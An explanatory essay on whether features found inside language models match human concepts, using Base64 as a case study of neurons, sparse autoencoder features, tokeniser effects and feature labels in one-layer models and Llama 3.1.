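# Whether the features language models learn match human concepts: the case of Base64

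## Features, human concepts and Base64

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers choose its design and the text it learns from, but an automatic training process sets the numbers inside it, and nobody gives it a list of categories for sorting text. Researchers still find patterns of activity inside trained models that track recognisable properties of the text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They call these properties features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies features, as examining a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

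Researchers usually label a feature in ordinary words, and people who want to monitor or steer a model rely on that label. This makes sense only if the feature matches the concept the label names. A concept here is a category that people have or could state in words. The way models learn doesn't guarantee a match. Base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits, is a convenient case to check because a short rule defines it exactly and web pages contain a great deal of it.

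### Tokens, activations and neurons

Before a model processes text, a program called the tokeniser cuts it into tokens. A token can be a whole common word, a few letters or part of a character. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small model whose tokeniser often splits a single Arabic letter in two.

The model takes the tokens up to some point in the text and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. In training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that define it) to raise the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. Bricken and colleagues trained their model this way on 100 billion tokens. No one labels passages as French or Base64 during training. If a model comes to represent such a property, it does so because the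 property helps with prediction, or as a by-product of something that does.

The model's layers sit between the tokens and the scores. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. Most current language models are transformers, whose layers combine two operations. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then works on each token alone. It multiplies the incoming numbers by a grid of weights, applies a simple non-linear step such as turning every negative number into zero, and multiplies the result by a second grid. A neuron is one entry in the activation just after the non-linear step. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, so each token produced a list of 512 numbers at that step.

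Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires (takes a value above zero) only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout, and some neurons in image models come close to this. In Bricken and colleagues' language model, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages browsers send to request web pages. Another, number 470, fires on Base64 strings but also on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One member of the team scored a sample of neurons for how interpretable they were, on a scale up to 14, without knowing which items in the sample were neurons. The median neuron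 scored 0, meaning the scorer could not even guess what it represented. This was one judge and a small sample, but the result fits what others report.

The usual explanation for why training produces such neurons is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons can give a separate neuron to at most 512 properties of a text, but far more than 512 properties help to predict the next token. The model can represent more of them if each property corresponds to a direction, that is, to a particular mixture of neurons, with some up and others down. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with each other, so when one is active, others seem faintly active too. This interference stays low as long as each feature is absent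 from most text, as Base64 is, because rare features seldom occur together. Any single neuron then contributes to many directions, so its activity viewed alone looks like a jumble.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data, and the geometry they found gives a way to calculate how much room a feature takes up. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, so finding one does not prove superposition.

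### How Base64 works

Computers store data in bytes, groups of eight bits, and many channels that carry text cannot carry arbitrary bytes safely. Base64 solves this by rewriting the data using 64 characters that these channels can carry (A to Z, a to z, 0 to 9, + and /), numbered in that order from 0 to 63. Each character encodes six bits, so every three bytes of data, or 24 bits, become four characters.

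Take the word "Man". In the standard character code the letters M, a and n have the numbers 77, 97 and 110. Written out in bits and cut again at every sixth bit, they give:

```
M         a         n
01001101  01100001  01101110

010011  010110  000101  101110
19      22      5       46
T       W       F       u
```

In Base64, "Man" becomes "TWFu". The letter M supplies all of the T and the first two bits of the W, and no output character encodes the letter a alone. When the data end partway through a group, the encoder adds zero bits to complete the last character that contains data and marks the missing bytes with equals signs. For example, "Ma" becomes "TWE=" and "M" becomes "TQ==". The standard, *Base-N Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006), requires this padding unless another specification says otherwise.

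The Base64 code for a word depends on where the word falls in relation to the groups of three bytes, which matters for a model that has to learn from examples. "Man" is encoded as "TWFu", but with a single space in front the result is "IE1hbg==", which shares no characters with "TWFu". A person who has memorised "TWFu" will miss the word in two of its three possible positions.

Base64 strings are common on the web and in email. Mail servers originally handled only plain text, so mail programs encode attachments in Base64 before sending them. Web authors use it to embed small images and fonts directly in a page through the "data:" address that Masinter (1998) specified, where ";base64" indicates that an encoded string follows. Cryptographic keys and certificates are often encoded in Base64 too. The web text and code that models train on therefore contain long runs of Base64, mostly with no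 decoded version beside them.

The encoding rule is exact, but the category is less clear. The word "hand" is a valid Base64 string that decodes to the bytes 133, 169 and 221, and any other four-letter English word is valid too. In the strict sense, a string is Base64 only if somebody produced it by encoding something. A reader has to infer this from the surrounding text or from the look of a long unbroken run of mixed capitals, small letters and digits. Programmers also use the term loosely for text that looks like encoded output. A feature could match one sense and not the other.

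### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, and there are more of them than neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The most widely used tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. Write x for one activation. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here f is a list with one number for each unit of the autoencoder, and it is much longer than x. Each row of the weight matrix W is a template for one unit. The encoder subtracts the offset b from x, and the better the result fits a unit's template, the higher that unit scores. The numbers in c shift the scores up or down, which sets a threshold for each unit. ReLU then replaces every negative score with zero, and the units still above zero are the active ones.

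The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from the active units alone. Each unit has its own direction d, and the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

If only two units are active, at 3 and 0.5, the result is b plus three times the first unit's direction plus half of the second's. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

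loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term of the autoencoder's loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the units. The researcher picks the constant λ, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error. With λ at zero, the autoencoder could use thousands of units for every token. A large λ makes it use only a few, but the rebuilt activation is then less accurate.

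Barez and colleagues give practical reasons for two details of the loss. It adds up the values of the active units because counting them, though a more direct measure of sparsity, would provide no useful gradient for training, since the count does not change when a value changes slightly. Every direction d must also have length one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without switching off any units, by shrinking all the values of f and stretching the directions to compensate.

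Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from their 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries (the full sets of units) of 512 to 131,072 units. They examined a 4,096-unit dictionary most closely. To interpret a unit, a person or another language model reads passages where the unit fires and writes a short label.

Neither term of the loss rewards the autoencoder for finding directions that people would recognise, and training uses no information about what the model later does with the activation. The autoencoder's units, or dictionary features, are therefore only candidates for features of the model until someone shows that the model uses them. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they lean towards the former because they found similar features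 in two separately trained models. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer the neutral word "latent" for a dictionary unit, since "feature" already has several meanings.

### Three definitions of "feature"

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, including individual neurons, directions in activation space and parts of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour). It attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Elhage and colleagues had already found the term hard to define in 2022, when they considered three definitions. Whether it is worth asking if features match human concepts depends on which definition is used.

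On the broadest definition, a feature is any function of the input, so "is Base64", "is Base64 or Korean" and "has a 7 as its third character" are all features. Every concept that a computer can test for then counts as a feature, and almost no feature matches a concept that anyone has. Both claims follow from the definition alone, whatever a model has learned. Elhage and colleagues object that the definition misses what made features interesting, because cat and car seem to be basic properties in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are not.

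Their next candidate defines a feature as the presence of something that people can understand. Under this definition, every feature matches a human concept. One can still investigate which human concepts a model represents, and Base64 may well be among them. But the model might also track a statistical regularity in encoded strings that improves its predictions and that no person could put into words. That regularity would not count as a feature, so researchers using this definition could never find this kind of mismatch. Elhage and colleagues reject the definition for a similar reason. If AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has discovered an important chemical structure, people may not understand it at first.

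"Toy Models of Superposition" tentatively defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. Curves qualify, because curve detectors appear consistently in image models above a certain size. It is unclear whether Base64 does. A very large network might have one neuron for Base64, separate neurons for encoded images and encoded text, or one neuron for all random-looking strings, including passwords and serial numbers. We can't determine which from the definition alone.

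The definition leaves the question open, but it is hard to apply. Elhage and colleagues admit that it is slightly circular and gives little help with features that researchers have seen only in superposition, which are the common case. It is also unclear how to apply it when a large network gives Base64 one neuron and a still larger one replaces that neuron with several narrower ones, since either the broad category or the narrow ones could be the features. Nobody can build the sufficiently large network that the definition requires, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder as a substitute. Superposition makes a small network behave like a noisy copy of a much larger one, and the units of the autoencoder's dictionary are an attempt to recover the larger network's neurons.

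More recent definitions still don't settle whether features match human concepts. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression, a test that the 2022 definitions lack. However, they allow that a concept may have no natural human description, so every feature has a concept by definition, but not necessarily a human one.

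### Where a mismatch can come from

If a dictionary feature labelled "Base64" fires on some encoded strings but not others, the model's categories may differ from ours. Sharkey and colleagues collect examples of such differences from elsewhere. Some image models recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape. A small transformer learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face, by using a Fourier transform, a method based on waves. In cases like these, the mismatch is a discovery about the model rather than an error to fix.

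The model may also have the category, but the extraction method may distort it. An autoencoder has a fixed number of units, is trained to use few of them at a time, and can learn only from the activations it is trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat conversations had one. By the same logic, a dictionary trained on activations from novels would probably contain no unit for Base64, even if the model represents it.

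Finally, the label may be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of Llama 3.1 that another language model had labelled. One feature, "references to coffee", also activated on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model the opening of a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature consistently detects the letters "coff", and only its label is wrong. A feature for any random-looking string could get the label "Base64" in the same way, if the passages given to the labelling model happened to be encoded images.

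It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. Ronge and colleagues found another feature, labelled as referring to hazards and influential experiences, that fires on the word "exposure" even when the subject is photography. They leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or the automatic label misdescribes it. For Base64, there are at least ways to tell the causes apart. Reading more of the passages on which the feature fires, including those where it fires weakly, should reveal a wrong label. Retraining the autoencoder with a different size or on different text should change a distortion that the autoencoder introduced, but not a division that the model itself makes.

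## What a one-layer model learned about Base64

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic came across Base64 inside a language model while trying to build one whose neurons people could understand. They hoped to avoid superposition by changing how the neurons work, and published their results in *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), a few months before "Toy Models of Superposition".

### The Base64 neuron

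In most transformers, the non-linear step in the MLP treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes the neurons compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one, and gives most of the total to the largest numbers. Suppose each neuron's activation is multiplied by its share. If a token strongly activates a single neuron, the activation barely changes, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays at about (4, 0, 0, 0). Activity spread evenly over four neurons shrinks, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A model therefore loses less activity by keeping a feature on one neuron than by spreading it over many.

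In a one-layer model of this kind, Elhage and colleagues identified a neuron that appeared to fire precisely on Base64 text. They could also work out how the neuron affected the model's predictions. This is much easier in a one-layer model than in a deep one, because the only step after the MLP is the one that produces the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token. Leaving aside a rescaling operation, each neuron adds to every token's logit its own activity multiplied by a fixed amount, called its logit weight for that token. If a neuron has a logit weight of 0.5 for some token and fires at 2, it raises that token's logit by 1, which multiplies the token's odds against an unaffected token by about 2.7.

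The Base64 neuron had positive logit weights for mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words, and negative ones for some English words. In effect, the neuron implements the rule that Base64 is likely to be followed by more Base64.

Elhage and colleagues described their study of individual neurons as exploratory, and there are reasons for caution about this one. They looked mainly at the passages on which neurons fired most strongly. In a later note, they were more pessimistic about this method, because a neuron can respond to one thing when it fires strongly and to several others when it fires weakly. They also added a rescaling step after SoLU, without which their models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. They suspected that this step let the model represent other features at low strength in neurons that seemed to respond to only one. The logit weights are firmer evidence,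 since they describe the neuron's effect on the output at any strength.

Elhage and colleagues also found a neuron for hexadecimal, a simpler encoding that uses only the digits and the letters A to F. In larger models, it seemed to split into neurons for particular characters, such as a "3" in hexadecimal text. They saw this in the models' own neurons, without using an autoencoder.

### One feature, then three

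The following year, Bricken and colleagues extracted features from the activations of a one-layer model without changing its neurons. The model has no neuron that responds only to Base64. The closest match to their main Base64 feature is neuron 470, which also fires on code and HTML labels. The correlation between the two is 0.18, where 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Neuron 470 raises the logits of Base64 tokens somewhat, but it raises those of other tokens, such as filename endings, much more. Someone studying the model one neuron at a time could easily have missed the Base64 feature.

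The researchers named each dictionary feature by model, dictionary and number, so A/1/2357 is feature 2357 in dictionary 1 of model A. Dictionaries A/0, A/1 and A/2 have 512, 4,096 and 16,384 units, and the researchers trained all three with the same sparsity penalty.

In the smallest dictionary, a single unit, A/0/45, seems to fire on every token of every Base64 string. A Base64 feature of this kind raises the logits of fragments such as "Qg" and "zA". If the model outputs one of these fragments, the feature fires again, so the model tends to keep producing Base64-like text. The SoLU neuron from a year earlier implemented the same rule in a model with a different kind of MLP. The rule also fits well with the loose human concept of Base64 as text that looks like encoded output.

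Three features in the 4,096-unit dictionary fire on Base64. Together they seem to cover the tokens that activate A/0/45, and all three predict plausible Base64 fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp". The 16,384-unit dictionary has many more Base64 features. Researchers disagree about why larger dictionaries split features, and some explanations have more to do with the autoencoder than with the model.

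The three features looked like a mistake at first, because a single feature had been enough. One of the paper's authors, posting online as thebasepoint (2023), recalled that the team had suspected many features of being bugs, then found that nearly all of them reflected some subtle property of the model. The Base64 features were this author's favourite example.

The three Base64 units have similar directions, which is one sign that they belong together. This similarity makes sense if the units have similar effects on the next token. Their encoder templates are also similar, but less so, which helps the autoencoder activate the right one.

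### Letters and single digits

A/1/2357, the feature that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, fires on Base64 but not on single-digit tokens. A/1/2364 fires mainly on those digits. The two features have very similar logit weights, and thebasepoint found that the only exceptions are the ten digits. When A/1/2364 is active, the model gives digits much lower scores as the next token.

This looks strange, because encoded data can contain two digits in a row. Bricken and colleagues propose that the tokeniser is the cause. It uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. Pairs of digits are common enough to become tokens, so the string "Bq89mp" is cut into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If the current token is a lone 8, the next character can't be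 a digit, because the tokeniser would have joined the two.

In a random Base64 string, each of the 64 characters is equally likely, and ten of them are digits. When this clue rules out the digits, the chance of each remaining character rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 54. A model that uses the clue can therefore reduce its loss on the character after each lone digit by log₂(64/54), or about a quarter of a bit. That is small compared with the six bits of loss on a random Base64 character, but the reduction is possible at every lone digit in every encoded string.

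People reading Base64 have no use for the category "digit with no digit beside it". The category is easy to state, but it only makes sense to someone who knows how the tokeniser works, and it should change if the tokeniser does. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how the choice of tokeniser affects models, describes several ways to handle numbers. Some tokenisers always split numbers into single digits. Some separate digits from neighbouring letters and then group them, often in threes. Others let letters and digits merge freely, so "q8" could be one token.

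The clue disappears if the tokeniser splits every number into single digits, because a digit then follows another digit as often as chance would predict. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen as models with this kind of tokeniser. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. The number 100 is one token in Llama 3 but three in Gemma and Qwen, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

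The clue works differently when a tokeniser groups digits in threes. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three from the left, so "12345" becomes "123" and "45". The next character after a one- or two-digit token therefore can't be a digit, but after a three-digit token it may be.

Plain byte-pair encoding does not guarantee the rule either. GPT-3's tokeniser lacks tokens for some three-digit strings, so it can split a run of three digits into a single digit followed by a pair. *Tokenization counts* attributes these gaps to how such vocabularies are built. With such a tokeniser, the model's clue is a strong tendency with exceptions.

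If the tokeniser explanation is right, a model trained on single-digit tokens should have no feature that lowers the scores of digits after a digit in Base64. The two models that Bricken and colleagues trained differ only in their random starting weights, so comparing them can't test this prediction. But the explanation accounts for the ten exceptions in the logit weights, and it would be hard to find another that does so as neatly.

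### The feature that looked random

The remaining feature, A/1/1544, fired on some Base64 strings and not others, with no visible rule. Brian Chen, one of the researchers, noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAg". This is the Base64 form of three spaces. A space has the number 32 in the standard character code, ASCII, and the conversion goes like this:

```
space     space     space
00100000  00100000  00100000

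001000  000010  000000  100000
8       2       0       32
I       C       A       g
```

The researchers noticed the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. Programmers often use runs of spaces to indent code, so the token suggested that the feature might respond to strings that encode readable text rather than images, keys or compressed files.

Chen then put the strings through a Base64 decoder. In the thread, thebasepoint wrote that every example on which the feature fired decoded cleanly into plain text, usually fragments of code. The paper claims only that the passages that activate A/1/1544 most strongly contain stretches that decode to ASCII, and that none of the strongest passages for the other two features do.

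A decoder has to know where each group of four Base64 characters begins, and a passage cut from the middle of a string doesn't show this. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose, for each passage, the stretch that yielded the most printable characters. This method makes almost any passage look a little like text, but long matches are unlikely to occur by chance. Of the 256 possible bytes, 95 are printable ASCII characters, so four random Base64 characters decode to three printable ones about 5% of the time. For sixteen random characters, the chance that every decoded character is printable is about 7 in a million. Bricken and colleagues also found no text in the other two features' passages, which is further evidence that the match wasn't accidental.

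It is less certain that "encoded ASCII text" is the best description of the feature. A/1/1544 might respond to familiar chunks of Base64, such as "ICAg", and most familiar chunks may happen to come from text. A test could use a common chunk that encodes something other than text. PNG image files all start with the same eight bytes, so their Base64 versions begin "iVBORw0KGg". A feature for familiar chunks should fire on that string, while a feature for encoded text should not.

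### How encoded text differs from other Base64

The arithmetic of Base64 helps explain how a one-layer model could tell encoded text from other encoded data without decoding it. The property described below holds for Base64 whether or not any model uses it.

ASCII numbers its characters from 0 to 127, so the first of the eight bits in each byte is always 0. In a group of three bytes, this fixes three of the 24 bits. Writing x for a bit that can take either value, the group looks like this before and after the encoder cuts it into sixes:

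```
0xxxxxxx  0xxxxxxx  0xxxxxxx

0xxxxx  xx0xxx  xxxx0x  xxxxxx
```

The four characters therefore carry 21 bits of information instead of 24. The first six-bit number starts with 0 and can't exceed 31, so the first character must be a capital letter or one of a to f. The second character is also limited to half the alphabet (A to H, Q to X, g to n, w to z and 0 to 3), and so is the third. Only the fourth can be anything. "TWFu", the encoding of "Man", fits these limits. The word "hand", read as Base64, breaks the first limit because it starts with h.

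A random group of four characters meets all three limits one time in eight. Ten random groups in a row, or 40 characters, all meet them about one time in a billion. Someone who knew where the groups began could therefore identify encoded ASCII from a short string with near certainty, without decoding any of it.

Ordinary text narrows the choice further, because it uses some ASCII characters far more than others. If a group begins with a lowercase letter, its first Base64 character is Y, Z or one of a to e. An uppercase letter gives something from Q to W, a digit gives M, N or O, and a space gives I. So the same few characters keep appearing at every fourth position in encoded English. In the standard that defines Base64, Josefsson warns that encoding adds a "characteristic probability distribution" that can help a codebreaker.

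The model's task is harder than this reasoning assumes. Its input is tokens, which may not line up with the groups of four, and it may be unable to detect where a group starts. It could instead have learned that certain tokens, such as "ICAg", tend to appear together. Both methods would make A/1/1544 fire on much the same strings, so decoding them can't show which one the model uses.

### How well the features match Base64

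To measure how well A/1/2357 follows Base64, Bricken and colleagues compared it with a proxy formula that scores how much a piece of text looks like Base64. The proxy takes the probability of the text if its characters were drawn at random from the 64 used in Base64, divides it by the probability of its tokens in ordinary text, and takes the logarithm of the result. Suppose the token "zf" makes up one in a million tokens in ordinary text. A random Base64 generator would write those two characters one time in 4,096, so the ratio is about 244 and the proxy is clearly positive. For "the", one of the most common tokens in English, the proxy is strongly negative.

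The correlation between the proxy and A/1/2357 is 0.38, which looks poor next to the results of similar tests: 0.74 for a feature that fires on Arabic script and 0.8 for one that fires on DNA sequences. The researchers attribute this mainly to the proxy being too broad. It also responds to hexadecimal strings, because every hexadecimal character is in the Base64 alphabet and a string of them looks very unlike ordinary text. The model has a separate feature for hexadecimal, A/1/3817. People also treat Base64 and hexadecimal as different encodings, so on this point the model's division is closer to the human concept than the proxy is.

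Feature splitting must also lower the correlation, because the proxy covers all of Base64 while A/1/2357 does not fire on the single digits. Random passages from across the feature's activity range still show that it is quite specific to Base64.

The Base64 feature's logit weights are less clear-cut than those of the Arabic feature. Arabic characters rarely occur outside Arabic-script text, but many Base64 fragments also occur in ordinary text. For example, "fr" could be part of an encoded string or the abbreviation for French. The researchers suggest there is reason to raise the score of such a token cautiously, since it may already be likely for other reasons. The feature most increases the scores of fragments that hardly occur outside Base64.

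A/1/2357 also has a close counterpart in the second model, B, which Bricken and colleagues trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Over about 41 million tokens, its best match in B, B/1/2165, has a correlation of 0.85 with it. The typical feature in A/1 has a correlation of 0.72 with its best match, and the typical neuron only 0.46. Base64 features turned up so reliably that the team used their presence as a quick check on whether a training run had worked. A/1/2357 is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. The evidence is weaker for models trained on other data, although the SoLU neuron suggests that Base64 features are not confined to this design.

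The researchers had not predicted the digit feature, the text feature or A/1/2357, which represents Base64 other than single digits, but they could explain all three afterwards. The features differ in how close they are to concepts people already had. Programmers know the difference between encoded text and an encoded image, even if they can't usually see it in the string, but hardly anyone would have thought of treating lone digits separately.

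The explanations also depended on outside knowledge of how the tokeniser worked and, for A/1/1544, on a decoder that turned the puzzling strings into readable code. If the strings had been in a private format with no published rule, the feature might still look random. The researchers picked this case because it came out well, and features that nobody manages to explain are less likely to get a section of a paper.

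### Base64 features in Llama 3.1

Dictionaries for much larger models also contain features labelled Base64. Neuronpedia, a website for dictionary features and their labels, hosts a dictionary of 131,072 units from Andy Arditi's work on layer 11 of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A language model wrote the labels. According to its label, unit 44479 fires on long Base64 sequences, especially images embedded in web addresses. It is active on about one token in 10,000.

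Unit 8736 fires about seven times as often. Its Neuronpedia label describes text that looks like Base64, such as the contents of security certificates. Another unit's label in this dictionary describes long runs of Base64-style characters, again with certificate-like blocks as the example. If the labels are accurate, the dictionary may separate images from certificates, a division people would recognise, but the two certificate labels overlap so much that it is hard to say how those units differ.

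There is also reason to doubt the labels. A different language model labelled unit 8736 "Code/configuration files" and unit 44479 "fv", which explains nothing. Neuronpedia stores no example passages for either unit, so a visitor can't check which label is better. Logit weights, which supported the Base64 features in the one-layer models, are much weaker evidence in Llama because layer 11 is well before the end of the model, and later layers can transform what a feature contributes before it reaches the output. The token that unit 44479 raises most is " Legislation", and only by a tiny amount.

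A dictionary for layer 17 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from the Llama Scope collection, has a unit that Neuronpedia labels "references to base64 encoding". It fires on only about one token in 100,000. The label could refer to encoded strings or to mentions of Base64 by name, as in a programming manual. "/Base" is among the tokens whose scores the unit raises most, which fits the second reading slightly better. None of the four labels mentions single digits or whether a string decodes to text. A short label written from a few passages would probably leave out both, as researchers did at first with the one-layer model.

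## Why predicting text produces categories people would not draw

The lone-digit feature in the one-layer model makes little sense as a concept, but it lowers the model's loss slightly whenever a single digit appears in a Base64 string. Training rewards only lower loss, so it can build in any distinction that improves the model's predictions, whether or not a person would notice it.

### What makes a distinction worth learning

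Suppose "x" follows a certain token half of the time and "y" follows it the other half. A model that treats all these cases alike has a loss of one bit each time. Suppose it can instead sort the cases into two groups, so that "x" follows 90% of the time in one group and "y" 90% of the time in the other. Its average loss falls to 0.47 bits. The calculation is the same whether the groups are "legal text" and "other text" or two categories that people have no name for.

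In general, the gain from a category C is

gain = H(next token | K) − H(next token | K, C)

where K stands for everything the model already distinguishes and H is the entropy, the average loss in bits of the best possible predictions. If C only repeats what K already contains, the gain is zero.

How often a distinction applies matters as much as how much it saves each time. If the token in the example makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text, the distinction saves about 0.0005 bits per token overall. A distinction that saves only 0.05 bits but applies to one token in 25 saves 0.002, nearly four times as much. Fine distinctions about very common words can therefore improve a model's predictions more than sharp distinctions about rare ones. People tend to pick out the sharp distinctions instead, and hardly notice how the use of "the" differs between a recipe and a proof.

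Some categories that people care about barely help predict text. Someone who opens an encoded photograph cares whether it shows a cat or a dog, but compressed image data looks nearly random, so knowing the animal barely helps predict the next few characters. Human and model categories are more likely to match for Base64 as a whole, because encoded strings look so different from other text that distinguishing them is useful both to programmers and for prediction.

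Prediction can also favour a category that combines unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four situations, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never overlap. A different token follows each. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token correctly and must guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 (in natural-log units). If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron for "A or B" therefore gives the lower loss, even if A is Korean text and B is a web request.

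This example does not involve superposition. Bricken and colleagues arrived at it after training models to keep very few neurons active, in the extreme only one at a time, and finding that the neurons still responded to mixtures of features. They concluded that a language model will generally do better by representing many features ambiguously than by representing a few cleanly. The argument is about neurons and depends on the loss that language models use. A sparse autoencoder minimises squared error instead, so it need not favour mixtures in the same way.

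### One word in one setting

The Base64 and DNA features belong to a common type that Bricken and colleagues call context features, which fire throughout a particular kind of text. Token-in-context features fire on one token in one kind of text, such as "<" in HTML. The researchers expected some token-in-context features but were struck by how many there were. In A/4, one of their larger dictionaries, over a hundred features respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

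Distinguishing "the" in different subjects helps a model predict text because the subject affects which word comes next. In the smallest dictionary, feature A/0/341 fires on "the" in mathematical writing and raises the scores of general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has separate features for "the" in narrower subjects. The one for machine learning raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra raises those of "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory raises those of "gauge" and "spacetime". These features are easy to describe once found, but it is hard to imagine anyone proposing "the definite article in texts on abstract algebra" as a basic unit of meaning.

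A/0/341 also fires on "special" and "this" in mathematical text. Like "the", these words come before the rest of a noun phrase, and the feature makes the model continue with a mathematical noun or adjective. The feature is easier to understand by this effect than by the label "the in mathematics", which makes the firings on "special" and "this" look like errors. Bricken and colleagues point out that every feature in a one-layer model can also be described by its effect on the model's predictions.

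The same reasoning helped the researchers explain features that at first seemed pointless. Small dictionaries contained units that fired on every occurrence of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. A model gains nothing from using MLP neurons for this, since it can learn what usually follows a "P" without them. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many features for "P" in particular contexts, each with its own effect on the next token. They think the small dictionary had too few units to represent these separately.

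Some categories reflect the training data more than the language. One feature fires on "pone", "pgen" and "pcbi", abbreviations for PLOS scientific journals in citation codes such as "@pone.0082392", and predicts the full stop that follows. It is active on 0.02% of tokens because the training text, a collection called the Pile, contains so many scientific papers.

To test whether a dictionary would find such patterns in the activity of any network that reads text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model and trained another dictionary on the shuffled model's activity. This dictionary had many features for single tokens, and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers could make little sense of any features except those for single tokens. So the richer categories depend on training, although the single-token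 ones may not.

To compute a token-in-context feature, a model must detect what kind of text surrounds the token. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, does part of this in its first layer. The layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and six of them spread their attention over a long stretch of earlier text, mostly regardless of which words it contains. Their combined output is therefore close to a weighted sum in which each earlier word makes a roughly fixed contribution. Gibson can read these contributions off the model's weights, using one sample text to set the scale, to find which words raise or lower a given neuron's activation.

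Words that raise neuron 704's activation at the word "the" include "favour", "London", "BBC" and "whilst", while "color", "mom" and "Texas" lower it. Gibson describes the neuron as telling Commonwealth English from American English. People make that distinction too, but the neuron also treats "keen", "Isis" and fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas" as signs of Commonwealth English. The fragments are probably there because the tokeniser has whole tokens for "recognize" and "emphasize" but has to cut up the British spellings, which a reader doesn't see. Gibson found at least a hundred neurons sensitive to context in this way and reports that their word lists tend to suggest a recognisable property, but the method is approximate and covers only the first layer.

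### Undoing and redoing the tokeniser

Elhage and colleagues found that early layers in larger models can bring a model's categories closer to ours, the opposite of what tokenisation did with the lone-digit feature. In SoLU models with 16 to 64 layers, many neurons near the input seemed to turn tokens back into words, which the researchers call de-tokenisation. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the tokeniser had split into "Trend" and "ing".

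De-tokenisation also separates words that share a token. Three early neurons respond to "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none of them responds to the English verb. Other neurons distinguish the "<" in Python code from the "<" in HTML and in chat logs. A bilingual person would also treat the German article "die" and the English verb as different words, so the model's categories here are closer to human ones than the tokeniser's are.

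Neurons near the output reverse the process. One fires on "st" and raises the score of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers" as "st", "rag" and "glers". Another fires on "n" and raises the score of "app" when the model is writing "nappies". This neuron makes sense as a step in spelling out a word that the model has already chosen, though "the letter n when the word will be nappies" is absurd as a category of input. Elhage and colleagues compare such neurons to extra entries in the output vocabulary that are available only under certain conditions.

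The layers in between contained more abstract neurons, including one that fires on a number only if it counts people and one that fires on clauses describing music. If this layout is general, how human a model's features look will depend on which layer a researcher studies, and features in the middle layers will look most human. This evidence comes from the same exploratory study as the Base64 neuron and is just as preliminary.

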